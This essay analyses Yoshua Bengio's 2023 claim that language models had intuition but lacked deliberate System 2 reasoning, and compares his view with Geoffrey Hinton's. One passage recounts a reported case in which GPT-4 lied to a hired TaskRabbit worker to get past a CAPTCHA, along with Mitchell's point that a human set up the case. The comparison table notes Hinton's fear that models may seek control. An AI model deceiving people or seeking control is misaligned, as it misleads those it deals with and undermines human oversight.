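# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 claim that language models lacked deliberate reasoning but might soon gain it

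## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that large language models such as GPT-4 had acquired something like human intuition but could not yet reason deliberately in a reliable way. He added that researchers might close the gap within a few years. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and then writes text one piece at a time.

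Bengio teaches at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind language models. His opinion carried weight at a time when these models were still new to the public. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that the two had led him to cut his estimate of the time left before superhuman AI from 20 to 100 years to 5 to 20. If deliberate reasoning was a large part of what GPT-4 still lacked, the time left depended heavily on how hard it would be to add. Hinton went further and held that the models already understood and reasoned.

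### How a language model answers

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce one token, it runs its network once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. The text so far goes in as lists of numbers, one list per token. Each layer updates those lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes.

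The designers fix the number of layers before training starts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, uses 96 layers whether the question is the capital of France or the best move in a difficult chess position, whereas a person can think for longer about a hard question before answering. Later passes can use the intermediate results of earlier ones, but those results are fully determined by the text, so the model can't use them to keep private notes. If a calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write out the intermediate steps as text.

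That is why it matters whether a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, reported that Michal Kosinski of Stanford and two co-authors tested ten generations of OpenAI's models on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one puzzle, the lilies on a lake double every day and cover it after 10 days, and the question is when they covered half. The answer is day 9, but the tempting answer is day 5. Given only the puzzle, GPT-3 solved fewer than 5% of such problems and never wrote out any steps. When the researchers added a line such as "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", it wrote out steps every time and got about 30% right. GPT-4 with a chain of thought got nearly 80% right, and the human subjects got fewer than 40%.

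GPT-3 was the same model in both conditions. Kosinski told Reese that "those models do not have internal reasoning loops," which is a fair description of a single pass. But a model that writes out its steps has a kind of loop, because each step becomes part of its input. Any assessment of what the models of 2023 could do has to specify whether they could write out their steps.

### System 1 and System 2

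Bengio took the terms System 1 and System 2 from psychology. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced them, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made them famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, such as answering 2 + 2, while System 2 is slow, effortful thinking, which most people need for 17 × 24. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) quotes Kahneman's definition, in which System 2 "allocates attention to the effortful mental activities that demand it". At an AI debate, Kahneman described System 1 as what happens to you and System 2 as what you do, according to flyingpenguin's *Kahneman Himself Clarifies Thinking Systems 1 and 2*.

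The standard illustration is a question about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents first. In a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Kahneman and Shane Frederick attribute this to how easily $1.10 splits into a dollar and a dime, and to a dime seeming a believable price for a ball. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Frederick included the question in a three-item test in 2005. According to UBC Sauder's *Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT)*, the test is meant to measure whether people can suppress a spontaneous wrong answer in favour of a reflective right one.

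The intuitive answer resembles a language model's output, because "10 cents" is the continuation that looks right, while working out "5 cents" takes a few lines of algebra. But this puzzle is a nearly useless test of a model, because the training text almost certainly contains the correct answer many times, and a model can recall it without any deliberate reasoning.

Slow thinking does not guarantee a right answer in people either. Andrew Meyer and Frederick ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on this question. According to their abstract, reprinted in Thingfinder's *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), the wrong intuition often persisted despite whatever reflection they managed to induce, and many people kept their answer even when simple arithmetic contradicted it. So a wrong answer from GPT-4 does not by itself show that it lacked System 2, since many adults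 who have System 2 also answer wrongly.

Psychologists also disagree about whether there are two systems at all. The best-known defence, Evans and Stanovich's *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), keeps the idea of two types of processing but drops the labels "System 1" and "System 2" (Stanovich's own), because they falsely suggest that the processing is done by exactly two systems in the brain. It defines the second type as processing that draws on working memory and allows hypothetical thinking, in which a person manipulates an imagined version of a thing while keeping it separate from the real one. Speed, consciousness and correctness tend to go along with one type or the other but don't define either.

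David Melnikoff and John Bargh think even this concession is too small. They argue that nobody has shown that the usual features, such as whether a process is conscious or intentional, cluster into two groups. For example, a skilled typist types intentionally without consciously monitoring each keystroke. People can't control whether they think of 10 cents, but the thought comes only when they intend to solve the problem. Gordon Pennycook, writing with Evans, Stanovich and others, replied that the theory needs only one defining feature, not a cluster. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a feature that correlates with no others predicts nothing, and that their opponents kept returning to clusters anyway. The debate continues. *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, a recent article on the competing terminologies, cites a brain-imaging study in which the same networks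 were active whether people judged facial expressions intuitively or deliberately.

*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a forum post that builds on Evans and Stanovich's definition, proposes that deliberate thinking is mostly a series of intuitive steps with a memory to hold the results. When someone multiplies 17 by 24, for example, 10 × 24 = 240 comes to mind almost automatically, and the effort lies in remembering 240 while working out 7 × 24 and adding the two. This is one writer's inference, and no experiment supports it. If it is right, a model that writes out its steps already has the rudiments of System 2, because each forward pass acts as an intuitive step and the written text acts as memory, but it may lack skill in choosing and checking the steps.

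Given the state of the psychology, "System 1" and "System 2" can only describe a neural network's behaviour. They distinguish an immediate answer from one reached in steps. Nobody has shown that either name refers to a mechanism, in a brain or in a machine.

### Kahneman and Bengio on the same stage

Kahneman had already discussed the comparison with Bengio in person, in a public conversation that also included Hinton and LeCun at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in New York in February 2020. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, quote Kahneman as saying that "System 1 certainly knows language" and that System 2 involves some manipulation of symbols. They point out that the remark about language contradicted Bengio. It did contradict the slides for Bengio's own talk there, *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* (2020), which labelled System 1 "non-linguistic"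 and matched it to current deep learning, and labelled System 2 "linguistic" and matched it to future deep learning.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb also report Kahneman as wanting a symbolic System 2 layer on top of deep learning. They have spent two decades building systems of that kind, and the words they quote from him are milder than their summary. Later that year he added a caution about the whole analogy. Human System 1, he said in a debate that Gigasquid's *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020) describes, covers much more than the System 1 of current AI.

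By 2023 Bengio was crediting language models with a mastery of language and an understanding at the System 1 level, which is roughly where Kahneman had always placed language. A critic could say that Bengio counted language as System 2 only until machines became good at it. A more charitable reading is that the 2020 slides were about conscious thoughts that a person can put into words, which are different from fluent talk. Either way, the border between the two systems moved between 2020 and 2023, and assessing the evidence requires a fixed one.

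### What Bengio put under System 2

In 2023, Bengio listed four System 2 abilities that language models lacked: reasoning, a world model, causality, and the ability to estimate their own uncertainty. Only reasoning is plainly about slow thinking.

A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is and behaves, which a person or machine can use to predict and plan. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, a 2023 post by Bengio and Hu, uses the game of Go to illustrate the difference. The world model for Go consists of a few rules, which determine what position follows from any move. A beginner who knows these rules has a perfect world model of Go but still plays badly. Bengio and Hu say that finding winning moves takes a very large network.

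In the same post, understanding causality means knowing that rain makes the road wet but wetting the road does not make it rain. This matters for action because someone who knows only that rain and wet roads go together cannot tell whether hosing the road would make it rain. On uncertainty, Bengio and Hu worry that a system can be confidently wrong if it settles on one model of the world, because many different models fit any finite amount of data.

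None of this is what Kahneman meant by System 2. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, System 1 maintains a person's running model of what is normal in the world, and a driver who brakes because a ball has rolled into the street uses causal knowledge without deliberating. Bengio's 2020 slides listed better world models under a separate heading from the step up to System 2. If a model's answers improve when it has more time to think, that is evidence about the reasoning entry on the wider list. It is much weaker evidence about the other three, since a system can deliberate at length from a false picture of the world.

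### The four parts of the claim

Bengio's statement runs together four claims that could be true or false separately.

The first, (a), is that the models had real intuitive competence. Good quick answers to questions that were not in the training text support this. Performance that collapsed whenever somebody reworded a familiar question would count against it, because it would suggest that the models were recalling answers. The Stanford tests offer some early support. When the researchers kept ChatGPT from writing out its steps, it still beat the human subjects, which Kosinski took as a sign that its intuitions might be better than ours.

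Claim (b) is that deliberate reasoning, planning and world models were unreliable, which is weaker than saying they were absent. One brilliant proof or one silly mistake is compatible with (b), so testing it requires measuring how often models succeed on fresh problems. It would be evidence for (b) if accuracy fell steeply as problems needed more steps, or if plans contained moves that the rules forbid. It would be evidence against (b) if accuracy held up as problems got longer, or if researchers found that an accurate internal model of the situation steers the network's output. Hinton's position conflicts with Bengio's mostly on this claim.

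Claim (c) is that something was missing besides scale, where scaling means adding computation, data and parameters without changing the design. Bengio and Hu thought that further scaling was unlikely to fix the unreliability. A clean test would be to build a much larger model by the same method. If the errors go away, (c) is wrong. If they persist, and a change of method removes them in a model of the same size, (c) is right.

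The word "ingredient" is vague. It could mean as little as a prompt that gets the model to write out its steps, which requires no change to the model, or as much as a world model held separately from the part that answers questions, which Bengio and Hu proposed for the long term. It could also mean a new way of training the same kind of network. If new training were enough, (c) would still hold, but Bengio and Hu's diagnosis of why the models failed would look doubtful. Bengio left himself some room, since he also allows in his FAQ that "minor algorithmic changes" might fill the gap.

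Claim (d), that the ingredient might arrive within years, is the hardest to refute because of the "might". Had nothing changed by 2030, Bengio could still have said that the possibility was real in 2023. Systems that reason reliably on new problems within a few years would count strongly for the claim, and a long stall despite heavy spending would count against it, though less strongly. The FAQ's 95% interval of 5 to 20 years is for superhuman intelligence, a much bigger advance than System 2. Bengio's reasons in 2023 were mainly the large sums going into the field and how badly he and others had underestimated its recent speed. The forecast could come true for other reasons, so its outcome doesn't determine whether his were good.

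## Testimony: what Bengio wrote and said in 2023

Bengio's claim came from an argument he had been making since at least 2019, not from testing GPT-4. He held that deep learning handled System 1 well but needed something new for System 2, and much of his laboratory's work went into developing it. By 2023 he knew the problem as well as anyone, but he also had a stake in the problem being real and in his own kind of method solving it.

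### The research programme before ChatGPT

On 11 December 2019, Bengio gave a keynote lecture in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. His slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), paired System 1 with current deep learning and System 2 with its future, as his New York slides would two months later. On one slide, after listing bigger datasets, models and computers, he asked, "Just get a bigger brain?" He thought that would not be enough. He said AI was still far from human level because it needed too many examples, relied on labels that people had to supply, and made "stupid errors".

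Bengio worried most about how networks coped with situations unlike anything in their training data. Someone trapped in a car can work out that the headrest might break the window without ever having seen it done, because people recombine things they already know. He cited experiments in which neural networks were bad at this.

His remedy relied on attention, a mechanism that lets a network select which parts of its input to use at each step. His group had worked on attention for machine translation, and it later became the core of the transformer, the network design behind GPT-4. In the abstract of the lecture, Bengio called attention a key ingredient because it can "focus computation on a few concepts at a time", roughly as a conscious thought does. He did not want to return to the hand-written rules of early AI. He also thought System 2 would have to run on top of a good System 1, because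 there are too many possible solutions to search without some intuition about which ones to try.

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, turned the lecture into a list of requirements. An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learning system favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For example, a network for recognising images may be built on the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Goyal and Bengio wanted more abstract assumptions, such as that a change in the world usually has a few local causes, or that each step of thought involves only a few concepts. They made the strongest form of claim (c) when they wrote that more data and computing power were "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases", and they cited the GPT-3 paper there.

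They also described built-in assumptions as "training data in disguise", which weakens the argument because it means that a system without them can partly compensate with more data. They conceded that the advantage of even good assumptions may shrink on very large datasets. If that is right, scaling might slowly supply some of what was missing. They admitted that how to combine all these assumptions in one working system was still an open question.

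Bengio was no less sceptical of scaling two years later. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an undated essay that DeepLearning.AI published, apparently in about 2022, he wrote that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap". He complained that researchers trained text generators only to predict the next word, not to build an internal structure of the concepts they handled.

### From March to August 2023

Bengio and Hu published their post on scaling in March 2023. They granted that scaling worked very well but wrote that more of it was "unlikely to resolve these reliability issues", mainly because a single network had to both hold the knowledge and produce the answers. They thought that better filters, retrieval and prompts might reduce the errors in the short term. As evidence, they cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for finding tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and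 noted that many of the winning tasks involved reasoning. The contest collected only failures, so its results can't show that such failures are typical or would persist in much larger models. Bengio and Hu gave no date for a solution and called their own plan long-term.

That spring Bengio also signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, but that machines could now pass for people in conversation and somebody could exploit this for political ends. He did not cite their reasoning ability as a motive for signing. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to say that GPT-4 was going to become autonomous.

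He was blunter about the models' reasoning on a podcast soon afterwards. Craig Smith, who published the conversation as *Yoshua Bengio weighs in on the pause and building a world model*, asked him what was missing from them. Bengio had tried ChatGPT on arithmetic. It did well with one-digit numbers but usually failed with three-digit ones, and it still failed when he told it to work step by step. "It's very weak in terms of reasoning," he concluded. He called the test "a little experiment". He gave no number of trials, lumped addition and multiplication together, and did not specify the version of the model. Still, his remarks show that he thought the model reasoned badly even when it could write out its steps, not just when it had to answer at once.

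In May, Bengio set out his case for worrying about AI in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. His concern was future systems rather than GPT-4. He wrote that current language models had "little or no agency" and that the dangerous systems did not yet exist, but that people would know how to build an AI smarter than humans across the board sooner than most had expected a year before.

On 19 June, Mannie (2023), a reporter for Global News in Canada, quoted Bengio on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she described as a hypothetical AI able to work through anything a person can. He told her that nobody had built it yet, but "we have something that's approaching it". He guessed that it would take a few years to a few decades.

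Three days later Bengio took part in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto, and spoke for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. In an interview before the debate, Griffiths, the moderator, asked why he used the word "thinking" for machines. Bengio compared what they did to human intuition. He called them "very impulsive machines" that could "blurt out things that generally are pretty good and sometimes completely wrong". People, he said, can look at their own thoughts before they speak and notice that they aren't sure. The machines lacked that ability and some of our reasoning and planning. As evidence that the intuition was real, which is claim (a), he said the models could solve puzzles that seem to require thinking, including ones they had not been trained on.

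Earlier in the same interview, he said that the systems "lack some ingredients, which I call System 2", and that lots of people were working on it. Finding those ingredients might take just a few years or it might take decades, he said, "but can we take a chance?" He had first admitted that he didn't really know when it would happen.

The FAQ, published on 24 June, contains Bengio's most specific forecast about System 2 that year. He thought it "quite possible" that current proposals for adding System 2 abilities to deep learning would "lead to radically improved performance in a matter of a few years". He described the chance that researchers would uncover the missing pieces within a decade as "significant non-zero".

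Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate on 25 July. In the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he compared his views with those of his fellow prizewinners, Hinton and LeCun. Hinton believed that the necessary ingredients were probably known already. Bengio and LeCun believed that researchers had mostly worked out intuitive intelligence but were "still missing aspects of cognition related to reasoning". However, Bengio's own research made him think that a breakthrough on the missing part could be close.

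In August he described how he had changed his mind, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and took the cases where it was incoherent as a sign that it was still a long way from System 2. Within a month or two he was more and more impressed. ChatGPT had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected at all, and could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning". With GPT-4, he wrote, "progress on system 2 abilities was apparent". Because he had also been working for over two years on a method that might close the gap, he began to realize that his old estimates were badly wrong.

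### Where the statements conflict

In March, Bengio and Hu proposed a separate world model for the long run, which would have been a substantial redesign. In the podcast with Smith, Bengio began with the same separation and then partly withdrew it, remarking that he was "saying the opposite of what I said earlier". He now preferred one kind of network that would generate whatever piece of a world model it needed at the moment. By June the proposed change was smaller still. In the FAQ, Bengio described a "working hypothesis" of keeping the present architectures and training them with System 2 objectives. The result "would still be a big neural net", and "minor algorithmic changes" might be enough.

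Strictly speaking, these statements are compatible, since he does not expect existing methods to suffice in any of them. He writes in the FAQ that his concern "does not rest on the assumption that scaling and engineering will suffice". But the statements differ greatly in how much researchers would still have to invent, which affects the forecast. A minor change to a training procedure might come from any of a hundred teams in any month, while a new architecture with a separate world model could take much longer and might never work.

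I find no such easy way out between June and August.

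## Testimony: what Hinton said in 2023 and where the two differed

Hinton's view shifted less in 2023 than Bengio's. By August, Bengio had moved from describing what language models lacked to describing visible progress. From May onwards, Hinton held that GPT-4 could reason a little, though not as well as people, and that it understood what it read and wrote.

### From May to November 2023

On 1 May Hinton announced in the *New York Times* that he had resigned from Google after ten years so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the company's business. The next day, as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, he told the BBC that GPT-4 knew far more than any person but did not reason as well, though "it does already do simple reasoning". He did not think the models were more intelligent than people yet, "as far as I can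 tell", but thought they soon might be.

On 3 May Hinton spoke at EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's conference. According to AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* (2023), he put GPT-4's IQ at about 80 to 90. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this would place GPT-4 above roughly a tenth to a quarter of people. The figure is hard to take literally, because Hinton named no test and GPT-4 had beaten the human subjects on the Stanford puzzles. A single score also makes sense only if abilities rise and fall together, as they tend to in people. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (2025) still noted "big dissociations" in models between logical reasoning, a model of the world and knowledge of one's own thinking.

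Hinton made his best-known statement on 8 October, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. "These things do understand," he told Scott Pelley, according to CBS News (2023) in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI*. He thought the models might well reason better than people within five years. *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, CBS News' shorter write-up of the interview, adds that he thought they currently reasoned less well. He also told Pelley that they probably had little self-awareness, so he did not treat self-awareness as necessary for understanding.

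On 27 October, Hinton lectured at the University of Toronto. He spent ten minutes on whether language models really understand what they are saying, according to the timed contents in Lifeboat Foundation's *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?*, and he said they do. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023) reports that Shalev Lifshitz, an undergraduate doing AI research, argued the point with Hinton and came away undecided. Lifshitz said the answer depended on the definition of "understanding", which was not yet clear to him.

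In November the *New Yorker* published a profile, Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), which includes an example of what had impressed Hinton. He had written "Fox News is an oxy moron" in reply to an interview request, and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it said the joke was that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

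Hinton said in a radio interview accompanying the profile (WNYC Studios, *Geoffrey Hinton*) that he had recently concluded that digital intelligences "might already be as good as us". That goes further than what he told the BBC in May. The two statements are consistent only if he was giving more weight to knowledge, or to the ability to learn, than to reasoning.

The profile also suggests why a missing System 2 bothered Hinton less than it bothered Bengio. Hinton told Rothman that people are "analogy machines, with a little bit of reasoning built on top", and that they use the reasoning to notice when an analogy has given a wrong answer. On the radio he gave the example of doctors, who begin by reasoning about patients and later just see what is wrong with them. If that is right, a machine with good intuitions already has most of what makes people intelligent. Bengio likewise told Rothman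 that much of the field's work had been "solving the 'intuition' aspect of the mind", but he thought a larger and harder part remained.

Hinton's example of machine intuition was chess, where a program had to learn to recognize a good move from the board, as a grandmaster does. The example is awkward for him because the strongest chess programs combine that intuition with a search through many possible continuations, and the search is much closer to what Bengio meant by System 2.

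### From prediction to understanding

Critics often said that a language model merely predicts the next word. Hinton accepted the description, but he told Rothman that being really good at predicting the next word requires understanding what somebody is saying, so training a network to do this is "forcing it to understand". On the radio he applied this to Rothman's own writing, saying that choosing the next word of a sentence draws on more or less everything a person has ever learned.

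A memory for common phrases is enough to predict some words, such as the one after "the capital of France is". But to continue "4,817 × 3,926 =" correctly, a model has to multiply, because hardly any such product appears in its training text.

The difficulty is that training rewards prediction on average, so a network can predict very well and still reason badly. For each token, training penalizes the model by −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that only one token in a thousand requires several steps of reasoning to predict. A model that does the reasoning predicts that token confidently and gets a penalty near zero, while a model that guesses among eight equally plausible options gives it a probability of 1/8 and gets a penalty of 3 bits. If the two do equally well on the other 999 tokens, their average penalties differ by 0.003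 bits.

Hinton did say "really accurately", and his argument gets stronger as prediction approaches perfection, because the model has already learned the easy tokens and the last improvements have to come from the hard ones. But GPT-4 was not a perfect predictor, and the argument doesn't establish how close it was. If anything, the argument suggests that good intuition comes first and reliable reasoning comes late, as Bengio described.

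Perfect prediction would not strictly entail understanding. A table listing the right continuation of every possible text would predict perfectly, and few people would say it understood anything. But no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts only ten tokens long, while the biggest chatbots, by Hinton's figure, had about a trillion (10¹²) connections. A network that small can predict new text well only by finding regularities that cover many cases. Some of those regularities will be about the things the text describes, because the facts largely determine what people write. Some understanding is therefore likely, though the regularities may still be shallow and fail in unfamiliar cases.

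Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of neural networks, attacked the argument on different grounds. In Toronto, Hinton had said Marcus was wrong to think the models patched together text from the web, because they stored only the strengths of their connections and no text. Marcus replied in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* that connection strengths can, in effect, store text. The *New York Times*, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, had collected a hundred examples in which ChatGPT reproduced long passages of its articles from short prompts. Marcus granted that one might credit the models with "some shallow level of understanding" but not with deep understanding, which for him includes common sense and reasoning about causes.

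Hinton also said in Toronto that when models make things up, they are doing what people do all the time. His example in the *New Yorker* was John Dean, Richard Nixon's lawyer, who testified about the Watergate conversations before he knew that tapes existed. Dean mixed up who had said what but got the gist right. Marcus answered that people rarely invent things wholesale, whereas ChatGPT had written that he kept a pet chicken called Henrietta. The two cases look different, since Dean's errors stayed close to what had happened, while the chicken seems to have come from a children's book whose illustrator shares Marcus's first name, Gary.

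Marcus's "shallow understanding" is close to the System 1 understanding that Bengio conceded to language models. So part of the disagreement is over the word "understanding", as Lifshitz suspected. Whether a network contains an accurate model of the situation it is writing about is a narrower question that doesn't depend on the word. Hinton's supporters have tried to answer it by studying what goes on inside networks, which gives more direct evidence than a prediction score.

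### The house-painting puzzle

Hinton's main example of GPT-4's reasoning was a puzzle he had made up. In the version AI Business reported in May, some rooms in his house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The question is what he should do if he wants all the rooms to be white in two years.

The white rooms need no work, and the yellow rooms will fade to white with a year to spare. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow, so that they too would fade to white within a year. "That's not the natural solution, but it works, right?" Hinton told the audience. Painting the blue rooms white would take the same labour and make them white immediately.

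The odd answer is in one way more impressive than the natural one, because to reach it properly the model has to apply the rule about yellow paint to rooms that aren't yellow yet and check that one year is shorter than two. Hinton said this kind of common sense had been very hard for symbolic AI, the older approach based on hand-written rules, because a program had to understand what "fades" means.

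GPT-4 could also have reached its answer without attending to the dates, by linking the puzzle's mention of blue to its mention of yellow turning into white. Changing the deadline to six months would test this. Yellow paint that fades "within a year" might not be white by then, so painting the blue rooms yellow would no longer be safe, and the existing yellow rooms would need paint too. A model that was following the dates would change its advice. None of the accounts of Hinton's talks mentions such a variation.

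On *60 Minutes* Hinton typed in nearly the same puzzle and got a different answer from GPT-4. The answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade, with the explanation that painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources and that the colours might not match once the yellow had faded. "Oh! I didn't even think of that!" said Hinton. The explanation makes a lucky guess less likely, because the model had to connect the fading to a reason for not painting. Both answers are correct, but a model generates its words partly by chance, so each demonstration is only one sample of its possible answers.

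GPT-4's success on Hinton's puzzle is decent evidence against the view that it could not do such things at all, but very weak evidence against Bengio's claim that its reasoning was unreliable. Imagine three models that solve 95%, 50% and 5% of puzzles like this one. A single success is 19 times as likely from the first model as from the third, but less than twice as likely from the first as from the second. The evidence is weaker still if Hinton tried several puzzles and showed the best one.

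### Sally's sisters

In a 2025 CBS News web exclusive, however, ChatGPT got a riddle wrong while Hinton was showing Brook Silva-Braga how he used it. Sally has three brothers, and each of her brothers has two sisters. How many sisters does Sally have? ChatGPT answered two. The correct answer is one, because the brothers' two sisters are Sally and one other girl. Hinton said he was surprised that ChatGPT still got this wrong.

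One wrong answer on a broadcast is weak evidence, since a model that solves 95% of riddles still fails one in twenty. Others had tested this riddle more systematically. Glide's *How to flummox generative AI with Sally and her sisters* (2023) reported in September 2023 that Vince Vatter, a mathematician at the University of Florida, had put it to some 60 language models and received many wrong answers. This is better evidence than one broadcast, although it shows how common a particular mistake was, not how often any one model fails on new problems. It also makes the 2025 failure more embarrassing, because the riddle and its answer had been public for well over a year. UCSF NeuroAI Lab tried the riddle on a voice version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2025, and noted that most models without a separate reasoning stage still struggled with many problems of this kind.

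The mistake looks like the kind Bengio had in mind when he called the models impulsive. "Two" appears in the question, but getting to "one" takes the extra step of noticing that Sally is one of the two sisters.

### Mitchell's objections

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against Bengio's side in the Munk Debate. She objected to the idea that the models had our kind of knowledge and to the stories people told to support it.

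Her first objection was that the models had no experience of the world. She told Griffiths that people have bodies and, from babyhood, act on things to find out how the world works. Much of what they learn this way is never written down, so a system that learns passively from text can't have it.

Hinton replied to such sceptics in the *New Yorker* that a model learns how the world works by analysing human writing, and that the writing is only raw material. He compared it to eating. The bits of his body came from other animals, but it would be "very misleading" to describe him as made of bits of other animals. The comparison is a good answer to the charge that the models only recycle text, but it does not explain how a network could learn something that no text contains. In Toronto Hinton conceded part of the point when he said that networks would learn more from video, and "much faster if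 they manipulated the physical world". He seems to think that experience helps but isn't necessary. Whether he is right depends on how much a model can learn about the world from what people write, and nobody in 2023 knew that.

Mitchell's second objection was that anecdotes reached the public without their context. Her example was a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, and had lied to the worker. Mitchell found that GPT-4 had no access to the web and couldn't hire anyone. A person typed everything in and was the one who brought up TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do odd jobs.

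Hinton's painting puzzle stands up fairly well to this scrutiny, since CBS broadcast his question and he gave no hints. The Fox News joke does worse because ChatGPT missed the pun until Hinton pointed out the space, the same kind of human help that was left out of the CAPTCHA story. Explaining the pun after the hint still takes some skill, but less than getting the joke unaided.

### The two positions compared

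| | Bengio in 2023 | Hinton in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the models understand? | At the level of intuition | Yes, without that qualification |
| How well do they reason now? | Weakly and unreliably, with visible progress in GPT-4 | Simple reasoning, not as good as people's |
| What is missing? | System 2: reasoning, a world model, causality and a sense of their own uncertainty | Probably no basic ingredient, according to Bengio |
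| When might it come? | Radical improvement "quite possible" in a few years, though it could take decades | Reasoning better than people's perhaps within five years |
| Why worry? | Somebody may find the missing piece before anyone knows how to control the result | Copies of a model can pool what they learn, and may come to seek control |

The second row shows hardly any disagreement between Bengio and Hinton. Nothing they said in 2023 suggests that they would have predicted very different scores for GPT-4 on a new reasoning test. Within claim (b), they differed mainly over world models. Bengio listed a world model among the things language models lacked, while Hinton told the BBC that copies of a chatbot all share "the same model of the world".

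Hinton's entry on the missing ingredient comes from Bengio's Senate testimony. In his own interviews, Hinton pointed to the rate of progress and expected it to continue, but he did not say whether larger networks would be enough or a new invention would be needed. The evidence for their clearest disagreement, over claim (c), is therefore partly Bengio's description of Hinton's opinion.

Hinton sounded more alarmed about existing systems because copies of a network can share what they learn much faster than people can. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing, while ten thousand copies of one network can each study different data and then share everything they learn by updating their connections. He also argued that chatbots had a better way of learning than the brain, because they knew far more than any person while having about a trillion connections to the brain's 100 trillion.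 This argument is weaker than the one about sharing, since it leaves out how much more text a chatbot reads than any person could. Bengio had treated this need for data as a flaw in 2019, when he complained that deep learning needed too many examples. Despite his alarm, Hinton declined to sign the letter calling for a pause, which Bengio signed, on the grounds that China would not stop.

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and 22 others, including Kahneman, wrote in the joint statement *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that current deep learning systems "still lack important capabilities" and that nobody knew how long it would take to develop them. But they wanted people to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical domains "within the current decade or the next".

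This shows that Hinton accepted that GPT-4 fell short in important ways. But lacking a capability is different from lacking an ingredient, because a larger model of the same kind might acquire the capability. The paper does not list the missing capabilities. It says that companies had the money to scale up their largest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and were also developing new techniques, but it does not predict which would matter more. Hinton and Bengio could both sign that without changing their positions on claim (c).

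### How much the testimony is worth

Hinton and Bengio both knew the methods firsthand, and both had come to think their life's work might be dangerous. Bengio also knew what other laboratories were trying, which outsiders mostly could not see. Their reports are therefore useful evidence of whether researchers were actively working on System 2 reasoning or saw it as a distant goal.

Bengio and Hinton's agreement counts for less than two independent opinions would, because they had worked on the same ideas for decades and were reacting to the same few products in the same few months. Both had also recently been badly wrong about the pace of progress. LeCun, their fellow prizewinner, told Griffiths that Hinton had thought human-level AI might be 50 or 100 years away and now thought it was perhaps 20. LeCun had seen the same evidence and said that current systems could not plan. He bet that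 models which write one token after another would disappear within five years. Credentials alone gave readers no way to choose among the three.

Bengio tried some sums on ChatGPT and Hinton tried a puzzle about paint on GPT-4, but neither gave a success rate. Claim (b) is about the success rate, and their expertise can't replace measuring it.

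## Theory: answering in one pass and answering in steps

Some limits of a language model can be deduced from its design, without testing it. The most important comes from the fixed number of layers in a forward pass. In 2022 and 2023, computer scientists worked out what a model cannot compute in one pass and how much of that it can compute by writing out its steps.

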